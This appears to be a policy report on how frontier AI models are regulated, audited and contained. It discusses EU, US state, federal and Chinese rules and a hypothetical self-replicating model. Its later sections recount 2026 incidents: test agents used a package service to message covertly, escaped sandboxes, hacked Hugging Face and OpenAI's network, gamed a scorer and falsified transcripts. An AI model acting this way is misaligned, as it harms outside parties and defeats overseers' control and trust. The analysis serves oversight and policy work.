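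By a rough calculation, a full system would need about 150 people. Apollo Research has assigned six people to one question at one company. ARI's plan covers five kinds of risk, so assigning six people to each risk at each of five developers would take 150. At $500,000 a year per person, including support staff and equipment, the total would be $75 million, which would fit within the budget that Khan infers from the House bill. Finding 150 people with the right skills, few of whom had recently worked for the companies they would examine, would be much harder than paying for them. ARI designed its plan to work even if a private audit market never develops, but the plan cannot work unless the government hires these people.

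## What the law requires now, and what the main bills would add

Congress has not passed any of these proposals, but the European Union and three American states already have laws on frontier AI. Those laws mostly require developers to publish how they manage the worst risks. Few rules require developers to allow outside checks, and even fewer let officials stop a release.

### The European Union's AI Act

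The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 55 requires the developer of a model that poses systemic risk to evaluate it (including by attacking it as an adversary would), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article does not require outside evaluators, so a company can comply by testing its own models thoroughly and documenting the work.

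The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the law, goes further. Signatories promise to have qualified, independent evaluators test their models as well. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched for a suitable evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so an honest search could easily fail. Meta declined to sign when the code came out in July 2025. Companies that don't sign have to show the Commission in some other way that they comply.

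Article 92 also lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when a company's documents don't settle whether it is complying or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may request access through the model's API or other technical means, including the source code. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk. It may also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary and appropriate. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a demand risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

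The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. They give it more power over AI models than any American regulator has by statute, but they apply to models on the European market, so a model that a developer uses only internally largely falls outside them. A recall order would also do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

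### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. It places the most duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Roughly every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

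SB 53 does not require an audit. A developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and its report on each model must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework or making false statements about catastrophic risk. This makes the company's voluntary promises enforceable, but the company still decides whether they are good enough. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the EU's maximum of 3 per cent of turnover would be $900 million for a company with a turnover of $30 billion.

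In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a way to gather evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, officials check the claims, and later laws can build on what both learn. So far California relies more on companies' disclosures than on official checks. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that the state still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

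New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments it closely follows SB 53, and it does not require audits either. But it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Illinois followed with SB 315, which was law by September 2026 and probably goes further on audits. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law builds on the three state laws and includes a yearly outside audit of compliance, with common standards so that audits work across jurisdictions. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, which suggests that the idea came from Illinois.

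The lawmakers behind these statutes do not think the laws are enough. On 3 September, the sponsors from all three states asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a joint framework, verifiable by third parties, for slowing development. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) argues that coordinating the pace of development is probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe, because AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act.

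### The June 2026 executive order

The main federal measure is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in early June 2026. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a classified standard for hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before the first "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive them.

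The Federation of American Scientists objects that one official both writes the standard and applies it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. These centres already work for the Defense Department in secure buildings and do not depend on AI developers for money. Their checks would improve the evidence, and the government would still make the final decision.

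The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that it has produced one anyway. The release of GPT-5.6 supports this. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but after showing the government what the model could do, it released only a limited preview at the government's request, to partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. The Center for American Progress quotes an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI could presumably have refused to wait, but refusing would have looked risky because the Commerce Department had just used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market.

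The argument rests on how two companies were treated over one summer, but it fits both cases. If this is licensing, it lacks most of what makes licensing tolerable for applicants, such as published criteria, a right of appeal and some assurance of equal treatment with competitors. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for its standards, requesting an unclassified answer within 30 days and a classified annex if necessary (Sen. Gillibrand's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) called the existing standards "opaque". The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

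### The FRONTIER Act

As of 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ a good deal in how hard it would be for the government to block a model.

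The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. It began in June as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that its core became a bill only seven weeks later, on 23 July. Trahan has since revised the bill, but the July text shows most clearly how such a system could work.

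The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether it followed that framework. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending, would also have to hire a licensed private verifier to continuously assess whether its safeguards were good enough. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time.

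The yearly audit is therefore a compliance review, and only the few richest companies would face an adequacy review as well. A company's wealth is a rough guide to how dangerous its models are, so a small company that trained a very capable model cheaply could escape the adequacy review, even though its weights would be just as hard to recover.

The test of adequacy is also odd, because safeguards would pass if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A more useful model would therefore be allowed to carry more risk, and the verifier would have to estimate benefits as well as dangers. A firm that is good at testing for loss of control may know little about how much a model will speed up drug research.

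A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. An order based on a preliminary judgement would last 45 days, and one based on a full written finding would last 90 days, so consecutive orders could cover 135 days before the Secretary needed another written finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

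All this would need a capable office to run it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the office's duties, which include licensing the verifiers, reviewing confidential incident reports, adjusting the thresholds and advising on emergency orders. The office would also have 180 days to write three sets of rules.

The most disputed part of the federal proposals has been their effect on state law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the June draft would have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years. The narrower July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, and its summary names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as examples of its targets. States would have kept their general laws and their rules on how people use AI. By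 December the sponsors of all three federal proposals had stopped trying to override stronger state laws. However, Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer's obligations could depend heavily on what its state required.

### Approval before release, and examiners inside

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This reverses the burden of proof in the July FRONTIER Act, which would let developers release a model unless the Secretary showed that it was dangerous. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had also called for a law placing independent monitors inside every AI company, because a voluntary scheme would cover only the companies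 that agreed to it.

The SAFE AI Act takes up that idea. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of it on 19 November while still seeking comments on the text. The bill would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. The government could also limit how quickly capabilities grow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, describes a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

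Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is fast for a new regulator but slow compared with how quickly the technology improves. Within four months, OpenAI's models went from never completing Palisade's replication task to sometimes completing it.

The Senate has also worked on a separate draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators wanted the bill to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block models, and override state laws.

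### What Anthropic proposed in June, October and November

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) listed several options for blocking a dangerous model without choosing among them. The agency might act if a developer had skipped a required evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified, not independent, or given too little time or access, or if the developer's own assessment or an outside one had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. To prevent abuse, Congress could bar the agency from acting on its own opinion of the risk, or require it to go to court for every remedy. Anthropic wanted Congress not to override state law unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its paper.

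On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. It would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic called the wording on state law "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

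The leaked draft took the June option that most restrains the government and raised the threshold from a significant risk to an imminent one. A company has an obvious interest in such a rule, but there is also a respectable case for it, since the events of the summer had just shown what officials could do to a developer without going to a judge.

In a November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI systems that build better AI, and pacing of the whole frontier. Embedded evaluators would work inside a company with access much like an employee's. The government could block risky training runs, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These principles apply earlier in development than the leaked draft does, because they cover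 training and internal use as well as release. The October draft suggests how much such principles can change when lawyers turn them into a bill.

| Proposal | Who examines, and with what access | What lets the government block a model | Who has to prove the case | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text; state law as revised) | Private auditors; for the largest developers, licensed verifiers with unredacted records at any time | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | July: no new state duties on audits, disclosure or incidents. Revised: stronger state laws survive |
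| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator, before release | Nothing further; release needs approval | The developer | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Government evaluators inside the company | A serious and immediate danger | The government, for an emergency stop | A minimum that states may exceed |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators who need no licence | A court's acceptance that catastrophe is imminent | The government | Overrides some state laws |
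| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, before release; yearly private audits | No power to block | Nobody | Overrides state laws on the same risks |

### One test result under three rules

Suppose a new model completes 17 of 20 replication tasks three weeks before its planned release. When told to copy itself to a poorly defended machine, it produces a working copy in eight of ten attempts. It has never tried this without instructions. The developer plans to offer the model as an online service and keep the weights private.

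Under **prior approval**, the regulator can delay a model's release while it asks questions, which the developer must answer. The developer might show that the machines holding the weights cannot send large files outside, or that the public version refuses to attack other computers. The regulator could accept this evidence for an online service but reject it for an open-weight release. Evidence about replication is always incomplete, and any gaps count against release.

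The regulator would still need to know what result is too high, and there is no agreed threshold. Requiring approval before release also would not cover a developer's internal use of a model before then, unless the law counts internal use as a release.

**A court showing of imminent catastrophe.** The model is released in three weeks unless the government proves in court that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The July FRONTIER Act's definitions give an idea of what that would require. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident, for example by evading its developer's control. The risk is imminent if it is present or impending.

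The test result shows only that the model can copy itself under favourable conditions. The government would also have to argue that the model will get the opportunity, that it or someone else will take that opportunity, and that a copy will then do enormous damage. If a judge thought each step was as likely as not, and independent of the others, the chance of all three would be one in eight. That is a very good reason to delay a product, but a developer's lawyers could easily argue that it is not an impending catastrophe. The government's case would be much stronger after a copy had escaped, but by then stopping the release would not bring the copy back.

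The July FRONTIER Act softens this by letting the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards, which allows 45 days for more tests. But the Secretary still has to find that the risk is imminent. One of Anthropic's June options would suit this case better because the agency could act without proving imminence if an independent evaluator concluded that the model posed a significant risk even with its safeguards, though much would depend on who picked the evaluator.

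Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could not stop the release, but the developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. Few companies would want to announce that their new model can copy itself to other people's computers, and customers, insurers and employees might put pressure on the developer. But if the developer thought the release was worth the bad press, it could still release the model on schedule.

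State law would not add much. SB 53 requires a covered developer to follow its own framework, but Anthropic and OpenAI no longer use replication to decide whether to tighten safeguards or delay a release, so a finding that a model can replicate might not trigger any action. The finding would not count as a critical safety incident, because no weights had left the company and nobody had been hurt. Disclosure is most useful when the developer can still reverse the release after the public reacts. It can do so with an online service, but with open weights the public would learn of the problem at about the same time as it received the files, when the developer could no longer recall them.

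The executive order's benchmark measures hacking, so the order might not apply to a model that copies itself easily onto unprotected machines but is only average at breaking into protected ones. Such a model could fall below the NSA's classified threshold.

These systems therefore differ largely in what happens while the risk is uncertain. Even a strict standard would let this model through if release is the default, while a vague one would stop it if delay is the default. The default probably matters more than the wording of the standard for a danger that testers can never fully reproduce in a laboratory.

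### China's rules and the non-binding international efforts

China already has something close to prior approval, though for different reasons. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Officials may inspect providers and require them to explain their training data and algorithms.

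These rules give the Chinese state more access than any American regulator has by statute, but they focus on what a model tells the public. They don't cover research or internal use that does not serve the public, where a replicating system might first cause trouble. A chatbot that avoided forbidden subjects could probably pass and still complete 17 of the 20 tasks. Chinese standards bodies have begun to address loss of control, and an amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls in general terms for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but neither requires developers to pass a test for replication.

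No treaty requires audits of frontier models. In September 2026 a group of heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Finland's president published. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, welcomed it as the first time heads of state had recognized that companies could not manage the risks alone. World leaders had also called for an international governance institution. Brakel wanted binding oversight, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China. He also warned governments not to shield the companies from liability in exchange for cooperation.

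Amodei notes that the White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The hotline could matter a great deal if copies of a model spread across borders, but it would not give either country the right to inspect anything.

Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The independent checks are most relevant to audits, and their value will depend on whether governments promise to require them or only to encourage them. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham would put international principles ahead of a dedicated British AI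 bill, so AISI will probably still need developers' permission for some time.

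## Keeping a model contained while it is developed and tested

Most laws and bills on frontier AI apply mainly when a developer releases a model. The most serious incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing, and OpenAI never intended to release the model most responsible for the worst of them. Developers run a model as an agent long before customers can use it, and an agent with access to a computer can damage other people's systems whether or not it has been released.

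### Why dangerous tests need the strongest isolation

Evaluators who test a dangerous ability remove the model's protections so that refusals don't hide what it can do. In a hacking test, they also tell the model to attack something and let it keep trying. This removes most of the restraints the model would have in public use, so the sandbox has to replace them.

The missing protections can make a large difference. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in one hacking test, a model's tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

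Complete isolation is awkward because many tasks require the agent to install software. For this reason, OpenAI's sandboxes, which were supposed to give agents no internet access, were connected to an internal service that fetched software packages from the internet. Testers could load the likely packages in advance and cut the connection, though an agent might then fail a task only because it lacked a package. Cutting the connection is more justified in replication tests, because an agent that succeeds in an imperfectly isolated sandbox could leave a working copy of itself outside.

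### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI resumed a round of hacking tests on 7 July 2026. One of them, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately, but by the next day some had found a way to use the package service to leave one another messages and reach the internet.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of a group of research machines. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm that day, eight days after the break-in began. The company told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls it the first publicly disclosed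 and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish by themselves.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, took part, but an internal research model of similar size did most of the work. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when agents were already misusing the package service. The company later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model and found that, as training went on, agents had sent one another more unauthorised messages and probed the surrounding systems more often. The training had also reinforced the probing.

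The large number of agents also made an escape more likely. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 agents and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 86 per cent. If the agents can exchange messages, the others can then use the same route.

### The warnings in May and June

On 12 May, an agent in training needed a missing file and left a note on the package service asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own. By 26 May, agents were using the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using this message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access.

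A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June. According to OpenAI's technical report, the responders traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the package service as a message board. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The activity continued until it knocked the service out on 4 July. OpenAI then took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. It restarted the tests on 7 July.

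The leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although staff had seen it about six weeks before the attack and again two weeks before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these sightings as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI also had software that scanned agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because the company had used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring. Still, the agents discussed the attack so openly that even a mediocre monitor would probably have caught some of it.

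### What METR and Redwood Research concluded

OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The two accounts differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI says a main cause was agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions online. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of these agents had already obtained the hidden answer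 by cheating but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got it, so they gained nothing from the attack.

*Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) blames the people who ran the test because the agents were pursuing a goal that OpenAI had set. But some agents attacked Hugging Face even though they recognised that this was outside their task, while others refused for that reason. A clearer instruction might have helped, but it would have given the agents that attacked no new information.

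METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. An auditor who relies on an agent's own record of its actions could therefore be misled, and should compare it with records the agent cannot alter.

OpenAI decided what the reviewers could investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. The review excluded the training incidents in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own network and the company's plans to fix the problems. The public therefore has only OpenAI's explanation of why the early warnings did not lead to action.

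### The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and the UK AISI

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found such access in six.

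The earliest of these incidents happened in April. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion. Probably neither Anthropic nor those two organisations would have found out if OpenAI had kept quiet.

An outside vendor supplied the environment for these tests. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages*, the vendor's set-up gave the models internet access they should not have had. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, helped Anthropic with the review. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has also acknowledged incidents involving Irregular and UK AISI, which it says were separate from the attack on Hugging Face. When several developers use the same contractor, a mistake in one environment can affect all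 of them, but if someone notices it, the contractor can correct it for all of them at once.

Cyber Daily reports that between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of UK AISI's 122 hacking tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's finding that the attempts failed and, as far as it knew, did no harm. AISI accepted that its design choices were partly responsible.

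By 24 August, Meta had also announced a serious containment failure, according to a notice from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026). The notice gives no details of how the failure happened.

| Case | How agents reached outside systems | Misconfigured? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | They defeated the isolation, using flaws that nobody had known about | No; OpenAI had tested the sandbox |
| Anthropic, April to July | A vendor's environment had an open path to the internet | Yes |
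| UK AISI, 25 to 28 July | The test allowed internet access | Partly; AISI blames its design choices as well as the configuration |
| Meta, by August | Not described | Unknown |

Checking a setting could have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but OpenAI's sandbox would probably have passed the same check. Anthropic still treats its incidents as more than operational errors. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it says it had relied largely on one layer of defence when it needed several. It paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers and briefly paused its own.

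More incidents, smaller ones, came to light in the autumn. *AI Guardrails Are the New Black* (Hunter, 2026) describes six that OpenAI disclosed in September, including one in which a research model wrote itself a note to stop following the rules. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got round restrictions on data. Some of the sites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the July ones, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company stopped giving models live web access in internal evaluations.

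### When the government runs the test

AISI's tests began four days after OpenAI said publicly that its models would attack outsiders to pass a test. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records criticism that AISI should obviously not have given such agents open internet access. If one of the most experienced government testers can make this mistake, a newer agency with less money could easily make a worse one.

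AISI handled the aftermath well. It began investigating within an hour of noticing the activity, contacted those affected, published an account within about a week and released some of the instructions it had given the agents. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that AISI also changed its test procedures. AISI planned an independent review by METR.

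Mandatory government testing would make containment at the testing agency more important. A single agency would receive the most capable models from every developer, often with their safeguards removed, and would run the tests most likely to go wrong. Microsoft therefore wants governments to pay for secure infrastructure as well as expert staff. Private auditors would need similar protection, so a licence to audit could depend on passing an inspection of the auditor's test environment. The agency that runs the tests should not carry out that inspection.

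### Standards for test environments

In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Mehta (2026) finds deep flaws in both developers' security and government oversight of AI. A summary by the Mexican university UDLAP, also titled *Out of Bounds*, lists enforceable containment standards, mandatory reporting of breaches during testing and stronger evaluation requirements among the remedies.

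The 2026 incidents suggest that a containment standard should require someone to confirm, from inside the sandbox before each test, that the internet is unreachable. This check would probably have caught the open path in Anthropic's tests. The standard should also assume that part of the sandbox will fail, since it may have flaws that nobody knows about yet. It could forbid any arrangement in which a single failure lets an agent out, and require monitoring of every test with a dangerous model.

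It should also state who must stop a test. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That rule would have stopped the run after the 27 June alarm, because the alarm was real.

An outside auditor could test the containment measures with a drill. The auditor would place a harmless program in the sandbox, have it try to get out, and time how long staff took to notice and stop it. A successful drill would show that the alarms and staff worked that time, though a capable model might try something the program did not.

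Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warn that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. This should reduce escape attempts, but evaluators cannot rely on it when deliberately testing how dangerous a model could be.

Outsiders know little about how well developers are prepared. In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards scored five AI companies from 0 to 5 on each of six practices, and containment plans received the lowest scores. The assessment graded only public evidence, so a company that scores zero may still have an undisclosed plan. Companies have some reason to keep the details private, because a full description of a sandbox's defences would help an attacker. An auditor with confidential access could find out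 whether a plan exists and whether the staff on duty have read it.

### Incident reports and the power to investigate

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argues that voluntary reports from AI companies have not been enough. LawAI wants mandatory incident reporting, the ability to investigate serious incidents, more visibility into internal deployment and a government able to respond, all before the next major incident.

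Reporting rules work only if companies look for incidents. Anthropic could not have reported its April incident in April, because it did not yet know about it. If the law punished reported incidents but did not require monitoring, a company would be better off not looking. A reporting law should therefore make developers review their test records regularly. It might also give some legal protection to those that report promptly, though too much would let a careless company escape responsibility simply by reporting. The panel in CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures* discussed such protection and how to stop people from abusing a reporting system.

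The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal for companies to log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review these investigations, and would try to find out how training and working conditions had produced the behaviour.

METR took no payment from OpenAI for its review of the attack on Hugging Face, apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR acknowledges that concern about deterring other developers affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An official investigator with legal powers could have asked why OpenAI let the June test continue.

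### Whether reporting duties reach an unreleased model

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so an unreleased model can qualify. It is less clear whether the attack on Hugging Face was a "critical safety incident". Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents falsified some records, but a developer's lawyers could dispute whether the other conditions were met.

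The EU's reporting duty excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it probably wouldn't cover OpenAI's research model. It might cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the same attack, if OpenAI had already put that model on the European market. Even the AI Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing from its definition of loss of control, so lawyers could argue over whether the definition covers an attack that began in a test and ended on someone else's servers.

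A clearer rule would require developers to report certain events, whether or not the model had been released. If they had been required to report any unauthorised internet access by an agent within 15 days, a report on what OpenAI's staff saw around 26 May would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the attack. A report on the 27 June alarm would have been due by 12 July, after the break-in had begun, but a 72-hour limit like New York's would have made it due by 30 June. A regulator would still have needed staff who could recognise what a few notes on a package service might lead to.

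Regulators also need to know which models a company is using internally, or they cannot tell when a report is missing. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. California's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use could easily have missed the Hugging Face attack, because only three days passed between the first message on the rebuilt board and the break-in.

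## How a government shutdown order would work

A regulator who receives an incident report in time also needs the power to act on it. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or stop an AI system after a serious incident. The bill is mainly for systems already in use, while other bills focus on blocking releases.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026. It was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to chair their caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

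A simpler Senate bill stalled in September. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would have required developers to build their systems so that people could shut them down, as Giella (2026) explains in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it. Paul says in Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) that Congress should hear from the industry and debate the rules first. The drafting problems in Lieu's bill suggest that hearings would be useful.

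### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The bill Lieu introduced in the US House of Representatives covers companies that meet three conditions. The company must operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, or a product that contains one. It must offer that technology to others, for example as an online service. It must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* notes that the details would fall to the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA would update the definitions every year.

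The computing test uses the market price of rented computing power, regardless of what the company paid. At an illustrative $2 an hour for a high-end chip, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, about 24 times what OpenAI used to train its larger open-weight model. If the price halved, a model would need twice as much computing to reach the threshold.

Because the revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, it could leave out the newest models. If a court treated each model as a separate technology, a model released in March 2027 would have no revenue for 2026, and the bill would not cover it until January 2028. A court might instead treat successive models as one technology. CISA could also settle the question in its rules.

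Rep. Ted Lieu says that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But a company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers could meet all three conditions, and would then have to be able to shut down the copies on its own machines.

### What a company would have to be able to do

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, CISA would have to require covered companies to maintain the ability to stop inference (running the trained model to produce output), cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The bill does not explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference. It also does not mention training, although OpenAI's agents were misusing the package service during training, weeks before the attack.

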